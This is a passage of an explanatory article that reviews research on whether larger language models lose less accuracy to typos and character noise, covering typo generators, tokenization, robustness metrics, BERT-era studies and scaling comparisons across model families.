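# Do larger language models tolerate typos and character noise better?

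## Typos, model size and what "tolerating better" means

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers questions by writing the continuation. Much of what people type into these programs contains mistakes, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a missing letter or two letters in the wrong order. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), a survey of the field, cites decades of psychological research on how people read misspelt text with little effort, sometimes without noticing the errors. Language software has handled misspellings less well, but many people expect the problem to fade as models grow. The question is whether models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, lose less accuracy when their input contains typos.

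Sperduti and Moreo found that researchers use "noise", "typo" and "spelling mistake" for much the same thing, with no agreed definitions. Character noise is the broadest useful term, and means any change to the letters of a text that leaves its intended meaning the same. Typos are the most common kind, but the term also covers shuffled letters and scanning errors, such as a zero in place of a capital O.

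### The four typing errors

Studies of typing sort slips of the finger into four types. Applied to one word of one short sentence, they look like this:

| Error | What the typist does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The museum opens on Monday. |
| Replacement | hits a neighbouring key instead of the right one | The musrum opens on Monday. |
| Insertion | catches an extra key along with the right one | The musewum opens on Monday. |
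| Deletion | misses a key | The musum opens on Monday. |
| Transposition | presses two keys in the wrong order | The musuem opens on Monday. |

To measure how much such errors reduce a model's performance, a researcher needs the same question with and without them. Real messages rarely come with a clean version, so most studies take an existing test and use a program to add typos. The typo rate is the share of words that get a typo.

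*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful typo generator called MulTypo. Given a 20-word question and a typo rate of 10%, it places two typos. It draws a word at random, weighting each word by the square root of its length because people make more typos in longer words. A nine-letter word is therefore one and a half times as likely to be drawn as a four-letter one. The program then picks a position in the word, favouring later letters, and one of the four errors. A replacement letter has to come from an adjacent key, and two letters can swap only if different hands type them. After a word receives a typo, the program halves that word's weight and continues drawing until it has placed both typos. It leaves numbers alone, since no reader could recover the original from a changed digit.

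MulTypo's typos seem more natural to people than those from a generator that ignores the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 15 damaged English sentences from each, and on average the participants judged 10 of the MulTypo sentences natural and fewer than 5 of the others.

Typo rates from different studies are not always comparable. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, also report a share of words, but they apply all four errors in turn to each chosen word, so "world" can become "w0adl". When they applied the errors singly, none of the four cut accuracy by more than 40%, even with every eligible word damaged. With all four together, the model could answer almost nothing. A 30% rate in their experiments is therefore a much harsher test than a 30% rate in MulTypo. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026),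 in *Brittlebench*, instead vary the number of typos per prompt, and the same number does more damage to a short question than to a long one.

### Tokens and fragmentation

One wrong letter can matter a good deal to a language model because most models don't receive text as letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, usually whole common words or pieces of rarer ones, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that these tokens are mainly strings that appear often in the tokenizer's own training text. A tokenizer trained on enough careless web writing may even have a token for "teh", but most typos are too rare for that. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 has a single token for "doctor", but it cuts "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro", while that of OpenAI's GPT-4o produces "doct" and "ro". This splitting, called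 fragmentation, gives the model more tokens, and less familiar ones, than the correct spelling would. None of "do", "ct" and "ro" relates to medicine, so the model has to infer "doctor" from their sequence and the surrounding text. Even correctly spelled words pose a mild form of this problem. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports 22 different tokens in GPT-4's handling of "strawberry" with various capitals, spaces and punctuation marks around it. A model must learn that all these sequences represent the same word, and misspellings add more sequences to learn.

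Fragmentation probably explains only part of the harm typos do, at least for large models. Zhuo and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters correctly spelled school mathematics problems, but forced the text into single-letter tokens. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4%. Cutting each word at a random point lowered it only to 93.5%. So a large model can read oddly cut text quite well as long as the letters are right. Typos can also do harm without causing any fragmentation. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of their 14 models, each with about a billion parameters, got it wrong, although both spellings are ordinary words with their own tokens.

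### What makes one model larger than another

Size means the number of parameters, which ranges from a few hundred million in the smallest models studied to hundreds of billions in the largest. Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways, especially in the amount and kind of text they were trained on. Researchers therefore usually compare models within a family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer released together, with similar design and training. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, tested three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion).

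Models in the same family can still differ in more than size. Altıntaş and colleagues warn that they can differ in how long they trained, and that the smaller Qwen3 models learned partly by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model. Distillation might therefore partly explain a narrow gap between a small Qwen3 model and a large one. Training models from scratch that differ only in size avoids this problem. Altıntaş and colleagues did this at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the expense keeps such experiments far below the size of the best commercial systems. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, so outsiders can test whether typos still cause these models to make mistakes, but cannot relate the results to model size.

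Models differ in training as well as size. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots, is a base model trained further to follow requests. Comparing a small base model with a large tuned one would mix the effects of size and tuning, so Zhao and colleagues ran all nine of their models in both forms, 18 in total.

### Measuring the loss

Clean accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly before the noise goes in, and noisy accuracy the share it answers correctly afterwards. There are several ways of turning the two into a loss, and they can disagree. The most common are:

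- points lost = clean accuracy − noisy accuracy
- relative drop = points lost ÷ clean accuracy
- flip rate = questions right when clean but wrong when noisy ÷ questions right when clean

In a hypothetical example, a small model and a large model take the same 100-question test. The small model gets 40 right on clean text. Typos make 10 of those answers wrong but happen to turn 4 wrong answers into right ones, which leaves 34. The large model gets 90 right on clean text, then loses 10 and gains 1 with typos, which leaves 81.

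| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 40% | 90% |
| Noisy accuracy | 34% | 81% |
| Points lost | 6 | 9 |
| Relative drop | 15% | 10% |
| Flip rate | 25% | 11% |

By points lost, the small model is the more robust of the two. By relative drop, the large one is. Neither figure is a mistake. Someone who runs a service and wants to know how many more users in every hundred will get a wrong answer because of typos should look at points lost. Someone who wants to know how much of a model's ability survives the noise should look at the relative drop. (The error ratio, which divides the error rate on noisy text by the error rate on clean text, would side with points lost here, and a correction for lucky guesses can move all of these figures.)

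The flip rate shows changes in a model's answers that the two accuracies can hide, because gains and losses cancel in an average. The relative drop equals the flip rate minus the repaired answers as a share of those originally right. For the small model, that is 25% minus 4/40, or 15%. The flip rate can therefore never be lower than the relative drop, and the gap between them shows how much instability the average hides.

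Published studies measure tolerance differently, and sometimes use the same term for different measures. Zhao and colleagues and Altıntaş and colleagues report relative drops. Romanou and colleagues report points lost under the most damaging alteration in each group, which gives larger numbers than averaging over the group would. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) defines the flip rate more broadly, as the share of all answers that change, including changes from one wrong answer to another. By that definition, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both had flip rates of about 19.5%, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8. More of GPT-4.1 Nano's changes were to answers that had originally been right.

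### Scoring higher and losing less

"Larger models handle typos better" can mean that a larger model scores higher on noisy text, or that noise lowers its score by less than it lowers a smaller model's. Discussions often treat these two claims as one.

Larger models nearly always score higher than smaller ones on text with typos. When Zhao and colleagues tested models with typos in 10% of words, the instruction-tuned Gemma models averaged 21.5, 48.5 and 59.1 across five tasks, from smallest to largest, and scores also rose with size in the other two model families. This is to be expected, since the larger models also scored higher on clean text. Scores on text with typos may be all that matters to someone choosing a model for careless typists, but they don't show whether size helps with typos in particular.

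The claim about losses is the disputed one, and a small loss does not necessarily mean a good model. Among 20 existing models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested on a wide range of altered text, the smallest average relative drop, 9%, belonged to one of the smallest and weakest, the 564-million-parameter XGLM. It had answered only half of the clean questions correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Its tokenizer also helped by turning decorative lettering back into plain letters, which spared it the alteration that hurt most of the other models worst. Few people would choose XGLM over Qwen3-8B, which lost slightly more, 11%, but started from a clean accuracy of 87%.

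There are broadly three views. The first is that size helps, and Zhuo and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models consistently lost less performance, across sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The second is that size does not remove the weakness, since Romanou and colleagues observed that typos alone still lower Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by roughly 2%. The third is that training, including the data, the tokenizer and any later tuning, matters more than size. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer's design has more effect than the number of parameters.

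Part of the disagreement disappears once we recognize that a larger model can lose less than a smaller one and still lose something. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reported both results two years before *Brittlebench*. Zhao and colleagues state in their introduction that size does not guarantee robustness and in their results that larger models are more robust. Both statements fit their data, in which models of every size lost points but the larger ones generally lost a smaller share of their score.

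Researchers still disagree about how much size helps, and under what conditions. The answer may depend on the measure, as it did for the invented pair. It may also depend on the kind of noise. In the controlled experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, greater size made little difference for most kinds of altered text, except the group that contained typos. Finally, the answer may depend on what developers do after the basic training. The largest models in use also have the most instruction tuning and the most practice at reasoning step by step, and either could make a model handle misspelt text better or worse, whatever its size.

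## What studies of BERT and its contemporaries found

Typos became an active research topic shortly before language models became large. According to Sperduti and Moreo, most text that programs processed until about 2010 contained few misspellings, and few researchers worried about them. Social media then brought in a lot of careless writing. In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk helped revive interest by showing that spelling errors, real or artificial, badly hurt machine translation.

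That same year Google released BERT, the subject of most typo studies over the next few years. BERT is an encoder, so it turns a text into lists of numbers representing its words in context and does not write a continuation. Developers fine-tune it for a task by adding a small output layer and training the whole model further on examples, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". BERT came in a base version with about 110 million parameters and a large one with about 340 million, a third the size of the smallest models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Its best-known successors were RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on more text, and XLNet, which was trained to predict words in varying orders.

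### Typos chosen to do damage

The most famous result of the period comes from Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. Their BERT classifier labelled 90.3% of short film reviews correctly. A program then searched each review for a single small edit that would make BERT give the wrong label. The edit had to fall between the first and last letters of a word of at least four letters. When the program could only swap two neighbouring letters, accuracy fell to 64.1%. When it could also drop a letter, add one or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard, accuracy fell to 45.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

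In these figures, a review counted as a failure if any one edit, out of what may be hundreds, changed the label. So 64.1% is the share of reviews that the model classified correctly no matter which single swap was made. Accuracy would be much higher on reviews with one accidental typo.

Pruthi and colleagues tried adversarial training, repeatedly adding successful attacks to the training data and retraining BERT. Accuracy rose only slightly, to 69.2% under swaps and 47.0% under all four edits, because what BERT learned about some misspelt words did not extend to others. A separate program that guessed the intended words before passing the text to BERT worked far better, raising accuracy under all four edits to 75.0%.

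BERT was the most accurate model in the study on clean text, but under attack it finished well behind a much smaller and older kind of network that read whole words. That network's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to the input format. The older network treated every unfamiliar spelling as the same "unknown" word, so most misspellings of "beautiful" gave it the same input. BERT's tokenizer cuts each misspelling into different tokens, which gives an attacker many more chances to find one that causes an error.

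In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) asked which words and which typos matter most. They measured how strongly each word in a review affected BERT-base's error, then put typos in the most influential words, the least influential words or random words.

| Maximum typos per sentence | Most influential words | Least influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
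| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

One typo in an important word did more damage than ten in unimportant words such as "it". The random column ends lowest because the method that targets influential words eventually keeps returning to words it has already damaged. But an accuracy of 39.3% is far below chance for a choice between two labels, and accidental typos are very unlikely to produce that. Even the "random" typos were partly selected for their effect, because the program picked the word at random but then tried various typos in it and stopped as soon as one changed the answer.

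Hitting a neighbouring key reduced BERT's performance most, and inserting a letter reduced it least. Sun and colleagues suggest that an extra letter often leaves most of a word's tokens intact, as in "applee", while a wrong key can produce a rare string such as "9wn" for "own". The effect also depended on the task. When BERT had to find the answer to a question in a passage, one typo in a random word of the question cut the share of exactly right answers from 80.4% to 35.6%.

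People noticed different typos from the ones that troubled BERT. Ten volunteers had three seconds to look at each of 100 sentences. With up to five typos per sentence, the volunteers spotted something wrong in about 41 sentences when the typos were in the least influential words, but in 19 when the typos were in the most influential ones.

### Typos placed at random

Later in 2020, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, in *Noisy Text Data*, aimed to measure the average effect of typos rather than the worst case. They replaced randomly chosen characters with their keyboard neighbours and tested BERT-base on long film reviews, single sentences from reviews, and pairs of sentences whose similarity it had to rate. Their error rates count characters, so the share of damaged words is higher. In a text of five-letter words, replacing 5% of characters damages about 23% of the words, and replacing 10% damages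 about 41%.

| Characters replaced | Long reviews | Review sentences | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

(The first two columns give F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false positives, and the third gives the correlation with human ratings. In all three, 1 is perfect.)

Part of this decline did not reappear when two of the same researchers repeated the experiment with the same noise, data and version of BERT in *Noisy Text Data* (Bagla, Kumar and colleagues, 2021). With 10% of characters replaced, they measured 0.88 on long reviews, compared with 0.62 in the earlier study, and 0.85 on review sentences, compared with 0.70. The sentence similarity result was close to the earlier one, at 0.62 compared with 0.65. They do not explain why the review scores differed. The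 smaller losses seem more believable for long reviews, which usually contain many clues to the writer's opinion.

The broadest comparison came from Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all in versions with about 340 million parameters, and ELMo, an older network with 94 million that builds its representation of each word from the letters. They fine-tuned all four on clean text, then altered at most one thing in each test text. The alterations were the four typing errors, doubled letters, common misspellings and changes of capitals. On average, the models lost this many points:

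| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Judging sentiment | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Finding names | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Rating sentence similarity | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Answering questions | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

ELMo, by far the smallest model, lost least on every task. It also started with lower scores, but in sorting questions its relative drop was smaller too. ELMo fell 10%, from 84.8 to 76.0, while RoBERTa fell 18%, from 93.1 to 76.0. Moradi and Samwald attribute ELMo's smaller losses to its use of letters, and *TextFlint* (2021) supports this explanation. In that study, typos in the names of people and places lowered ELMo's score by 6.3 points and those of two versions of BERT-base by 7.2 and 10.0. ELMo and BERT-base are similar in size, so size is unlikely to be the reason.

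### Base and large versions of the same model

These studies don't show whether a larger BERT handles typos and character noise better than a smaller one. Sun and colleagues used only BERT-base, as did Kumar and colleagues, while Moradi and Samwald used only BERT-large. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the widely used CheckList behavioural tests, tested both sizes, but on different tasks, with the base model on sentiment and the large one on reading comprehension.

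Comparing results across papers is a poor way to tell whether larger models tolerate typos better. One typo in a random word lowered BERT-base's score by 6.8 points in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. In the experiment by Moradi and Samwald, on sentences from the same collection of reviews, one random typing error of any of the four kinds lowered BERT-large's score by 14 to 17 points. The larger model lost at least twice as many points, but the two studies also differed in their typo generators and fine-tuning. Even with the same model and the same noise, the losses on long reviews reported in the two *Noisy Text Data* papers differed by 25 points.

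Bagla and colleagues came closest to a proper test, though with a different model, Google's T5. They fine-tuned two sizes, with about 60 and 220 million parameters, to summarise bills from the US Congress, and scored the summaries by how many words they shared with human ones. With 10% of characters replaced, T5-small fell from 57.0 to 49.8, a relative drop of 13%, and T5-base fell from 60.8 to 55.3, a drop of 9%. With 25% replaced, the drops were 23% and 18%. The larger model lost less in both absolute and relative terms, but this is one pair of models on one task. BART-base, which is smaller than T5-base and was trained to repair damaged text, fell only 5% with 10% of characters replaced, from 57.8 to 54.9. Choosing BART-base over T5-base therefore reduced the relative drop about as much as choosing T5-base over T5-small.

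In a later comparison, typos lowered the smaller model's score more, but how much more depended on the confidence cut-off used in scoring. *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification* (2024) tested BERT-base and DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from BERT, on suggesting possible diagnoses. With the default cut-off of 0.5 for the model's confidence in a diagnosis, typos lowered both scores by nearly the same amount, from 99.94 to 98.08 for BERT-base and from 99.83 to 97.83 for DistilBERT. With a cut-off of 0.95, DistilBERT's drop was much larger, from 98.26 to 93.78.

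Researchers did compare BERT-base and BERT-large under other kinds of attack. *EFSG* (2020) used sentences that a program had evolved to fool BERT. They fooled BERT-large less often than BERT-base when the task was to recognise paraphrases, but more often in almost every test set when it was to judge grammar. RoBERTa-base did better than BERT-large on both tasks, getting 46% of the sentences wrong against 77% on paraphrases, and 48% against 84% on grammar. *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021) added misleading answer options to an exam. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa held up better than the base versions, but ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, showed the reverse under one of the two decoys. Neither attack involved typos, so research in the BERT period left almost untested whether larger models tolerate them better.

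### What people expected of larger models

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) compared the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa with older networks. In one test, the models judged whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, with a typo in one word of the second. BERT lost 6.5 points, XLNet 5.7 and RoBERTa 4.7, so the models that were more accurate on clean text lost less. Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that models became more robust as they became better at their main task. They also suggested, without direct evidence, that the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining might explain the advantage over older networks.

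Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, found the same pattern on English exams for school pupils. They swapped letters in 7% of the words, mostly keywords needed for the answer. BERT-large fell from 68.5% to 48.8% (29% in relative terms), RoBERTa-large from 83.7% to 69.4% (17%), and the largest ALBERT from 86.0% to 73.0% (15%).

These experiments do little to show that larger models lose less accuracy to typos. That was a reasonable guess, because larger models are usually better and better models seemed to lose less. But RoBERTa-large and BERT-large have the same design and about the same number of parameters, so the gap between them must come from training. The newer models' advantage over older networks was also inconsistent. In the study by Aspillaga and colleagues, one simple network fell from 70.2% to 65.0% after one typo,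 a relative drop of 7.4%, compared with 7.6% for BERT-large.

Rather than rely on size, other researchers changed how models read text. *CharacterBERT* (2020) replaced BERT's tokens with a representation built from letters. On medical text, it beat BERT by less than one point when the test was clean, but by about five points when 40% of the tokens were misspelled. *ByT5* (2021) dropped tokens altogether and read text as bytes, the units in which computers store letters. Its scores fell less under every kind of noise tested than those of mT5, a token-based model with the same 1.23 billion parameters.

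### Why these results do not transfer directly to chat models

Most of these classifiers were fine-tuned only on clean text, which did little to teach them that "inspird" and "inspire" should lead to the same answer. In *CharBERT* (2020), typos in about half the words lowered BERT-base's score from 90.7% to 63.4% on a test of whether a passage answers a question. After further general training on text with artificial typos, the same model scored 75.8%. Chat models learn from far more text, including much careless writing, and answer most questions without task-specific fine-tuning. The two *Noisy Text Data* papers are exceptions among the encoder studies because they put typos in the training data as well as the test data. Their results show how well BERT learns from noisy examples, not how well it copes with unexpected typos.

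Typos chosen to fool a particular model target that model's weaknesses. Sun and colleagues selected typos against BERT and also tested them on a simpler classifier. Five per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6% and the simpler classifier's from 85.4% to 75.8%. Ordinary typing doesn't involve searching for typos that fool a model, so chat models also need separate tests for chosen and random typos.

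Some of the random noise was also much heavier than the noise in ordinary typing. Aspillaga and colleagues put a keyboard error in every word of the passages the models had to extract answers from, and RoBERTa-large's score fell from 85.8% to 30.4%. When they instead used real misspellings, in every word for which they could find one, it scored 54.9%.

Fewer papers on misspellings appeared as large language models arrived, and Sperduti and Moreo suspect that the cost of experimenting with such models discouraged work on new remedies. The BERT period lacked comparisons of model size, but researchers such as Zhao and colleagues later made them. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) also compared BERT's multilingual relatives mBERT and XLM-R with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

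## The case that larger models tolerate typos better

Since 2024, researchers have compared different sizes of the same language model, and in most of their experiments typos hurt the larger models less. Some measured how much accuracy each size loses to typos. Others looked inside the models and found that they recover the intended words from misspelled ones, which seems to happen earlier in larger models.

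### Losing a smaller share of correct answers

In one of the first such comparisons, in 2024, Chai and colleagues asked the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to unscramble single words, such as "nad" for "and". The larger version solved more of them, especially among words of up to 12 letters, and both struggled with longer ones. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size. This task tests skill with letters, though, and it has no typo-free version to show how much accuracy is lost to typos. Chai and colleagues also added, removed and replaced characters in exam questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, and accuracy clearly fell for every model, whatever its size.

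Zhao and colleagues made a broader comparison with more realistic typos. They ran their Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on five tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, exam questions, school mathematics and translation. The tests covered 12 languages, though not every task was available in all of them. Typos went into the text of each task and never into the instructions, and MulTypo spared number words such as "hundred" as well as digits. With typos in 10% of words, the average scores of the instruction-tuned models had these relative drops:

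| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

In Gemma and OLMo, each step up in size made the drop smaller, and the largest model lost less than half the share that the smallest did. (In points lost, the smallest and largest models are much closer together.)

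Qwen3 doesn't fit the pattern. Its largest model lost the same share as its smallest, and the middle one lost the most. One possible reason is that the sizes were closer together. The largest Qwen3 model was less than five times the size of the smallest, compared with 12 times in Gemma and 13 times in OLMo. Guessing may also have played a part. Three of the five tasks offer a choice of three or four answers, so a weak model gets a good part of its score by luck, and typos don't lower that part. This could make the smallest Qwen3 model seem more tolerant of typos than it is. Zhao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

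Zhuo and colleagues tested many more sizes of Qwen3 under much heavier noise. They damaged school mathematics problems by making all four typing errors in each chosen word, and separately by shuffling all the letters of each chosen word. Shuffling turned "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber" into "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". Both methods left digits and very short words alone. These are the shares of problems that the models solved with Qwen3's optional "thinking" mode off:

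| Parameters | Clean | Typos in 30% of words | 30% of words shuffled | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 59.0% | 17.2% | 26.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4% | 30.1% | 44.8% | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.9% | 33.1% | 57.5% | 7.1% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 45.9% | 67.0% | 14.0% |
| 14 billion | 94.7% | 54.0% | 75.8% | 26.7% |
| 30 billion (3 active) | 94.1% | 48.2% | 71.6% | 40.7% |
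| 32 billion | 95.8% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
| 235 billion (22 active) | 94.8% | 50.3% | 85.7% | 71.6% |

This is probably the best evidence that size helps. The models with 8 billion or more parameters all scored between 93% and 96% on clean text, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the gaps between them on noisy text, and measuring points lost or relative drop leads to the same conclusion. With every word shuffled, the 8-billion model solved 14% of the problems and the 32-billion model solved 62%. With typos in 30% of words, they solved 46% and 62%.

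The typo column has two exceptions. The 235-billion-parameter model did worse than the 32-billion one, and the 30-billion model did worse than the 14-billion one. The 235-billion and 30-billion models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (22 billion and 3 billion, respectively). Their typo results are roughly what one would expect from their active parameter counts. But with every word shuffled, the 30-billion model easily beat the 14-billion one, so total size seems to matter for some kinds of noise and active size for others.

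Memorisation could also be inflating the larger models' scores. The mathematics problems come from GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, so a large model may recognise a garbled problem that it saw in training. Zhao and colleagues ran a small test that is less open to this objection. They used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition for school pupils, and tested them in English, German, French, Russian and Bengali. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so it can't have trained on the 2026 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes lucky guesses rare.

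As the typo rate rose to 10%, 40% and 70%, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model held up better than the 1.7- and 4-billion ones, although it also lost accuracy at the higher rates. Qwen3 had shown no benefit from size on the five easier tasks. The test is small, however, so a single problem changes a model's accuracy in a language by 1.7 points.

### Starting every model at 100%

A model that answers more questions correctly can lose more points when typos are added. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, avoided this problem by testing each model only on questions it had already answered correctly. Every model started at 100%, so points lost, relative drop and flip rate are all equal.

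The task was to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 model, Tsuji and colleagues kept the 5,000 definitions for which the model gave the right word the highest probability. They kept 1,000 for the Llama models, because the smallest could not supply 5,000. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words of the definition, which might give "a youneg s5wan". A single typo cost the models this much:

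| Family | Points lost (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 14 (2 billion), 7 (9 billion), 5 (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 31 (1 billion), 10 (3 billion), 6 (8 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 8 (3 billion), 8 (7 billion), 5 (14 billion), 4 (32 billion) |

Larger models lost less accuracy in all three families, except for a tie between the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. When Tsuji and colleagues added more typos, up to 16 per definition, all the models declined, but the larger ones still kept more of their accuracy.

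Two features of the design may exaggerate the benefit of size. Tsuji and colleagues put the typos in the words that were most important for the smallest model sharing a tokenizer with the others, and a larger model might depend on other words. The larger models were also probably more confident in their 5,000 best answers than the smaller models were in theirs, and a typo is less likely to change a confident answer. Neither feature seems enough to explain a difference as large as 31 points against 6, but they could account for some of the smaller gaps.

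### Correct letters in unfamiliar tokens

A typo usually brings both a wrong letter and fragmentation. Zhuo and colleagues separated the two by leaving every letter of the mathematics problems correct and feeding them in one character at a time. Any loss must then come from fragmentation. The first section gave the result for one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which hardly suffered. Smaller models suffered far more:

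| Model | Normal tokens | One character at a time | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.9% | 24.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 85.3% | 58.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.9% | 86.4% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.2% | 86.8% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.6% | 93.0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8% | 69.6% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6% | 88.3% | 6% |

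(The clean score of the 1.7-billion model is higher here than the 77.4% in the typo experiments. Measured from the lower figure, its relative drop would be 24%, which leaves the pattern intact.)

Qwen3's handling of fragmented words improves mostly between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, with little left to gain beyond that. The larger models' advantage with typos must therefore have another source as well. The 4-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points to fragmentation alone, but 57.8 points when 30% of the words contained typos. From about that size upward, working out which letters are wrong seems much harder for a model than reading a word in pieces.

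Yang, Yang and colleagues found the same trend when they fed other models text split into single characters (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, 2026). On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Gemma 2 lost 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters and 3.5 with 9 billion.

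The trend holds within model families but not across them. Mistral 7B, an older model, lost 58.4 points on the same questions and ended up at 25.1%, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. A Qwen2.5 model a fifth of its size still scored 65%. So 7 billion parameters can be enough for a model to tolerate typos, but that size doesn't guarantee it.

### How a model restores a misspelled word

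A model can often make sense of a misspelled word because the remaining letters still identify it. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how often the letters of a scrambled word still identify it. ("Typoglycemia" is a popular name for people's ability to read words whose inner letters are out of order.) They searched the roughly 1.1 million distinct words of the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, for words that scrambling could make identical, such as "form" and "from". Only 0.12% of the words have such a match when the first and last letters stay in place, rising to 1.3% when all the letters can move.

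Context settles most of the remaining cases. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out these ambiguous words in about 2.6 million sentences and used BERT to choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 97% of the time. They did not compare model sizes, but they used the base version of BERT, which is tiny by current standards. So choosing between two known words in an otherwise clean sentence evidently doesn't require a large model. The harder part must be getting from a jumble of tokens to the candidate words. Replaced and missing letters make this even harder because they destroy information that scrambling preserves.

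After the tokenizer splits text into tokens, a language model processes them in layers, 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and every layer revises the list in two stages. First, attention heads copy information to each token from the tokens before it. Then neurons, small units that each respond to a particular pattern in the list, add to its numbers.

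For "doctro", which Llama's tokenizer cuts into "do", "ct" and "ro", the process appears to go like this:

1. The model looks up the numbers for the three pieces.
2. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "do" and "ct" to the last piece, "ro".
3. Neurons respond to the combination, and the numbers for "ro" come to resemble those for "doctor".
4. Further layers draw on the surrounding text if the word is still in doubt, and then use the restored word to work out the answer.

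No single experiment has followed a typo through all four steps. Three studies cover different parts of the process, mostly without comparing sizes.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tracked how a word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, changes from layer to layer. They took words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and scrambled some or all of the letters between the first and the last, so that "relationship" became "relatinioshp". At each layer, they compared the vector for the last token of the scrambled word with the vector for the correct word using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

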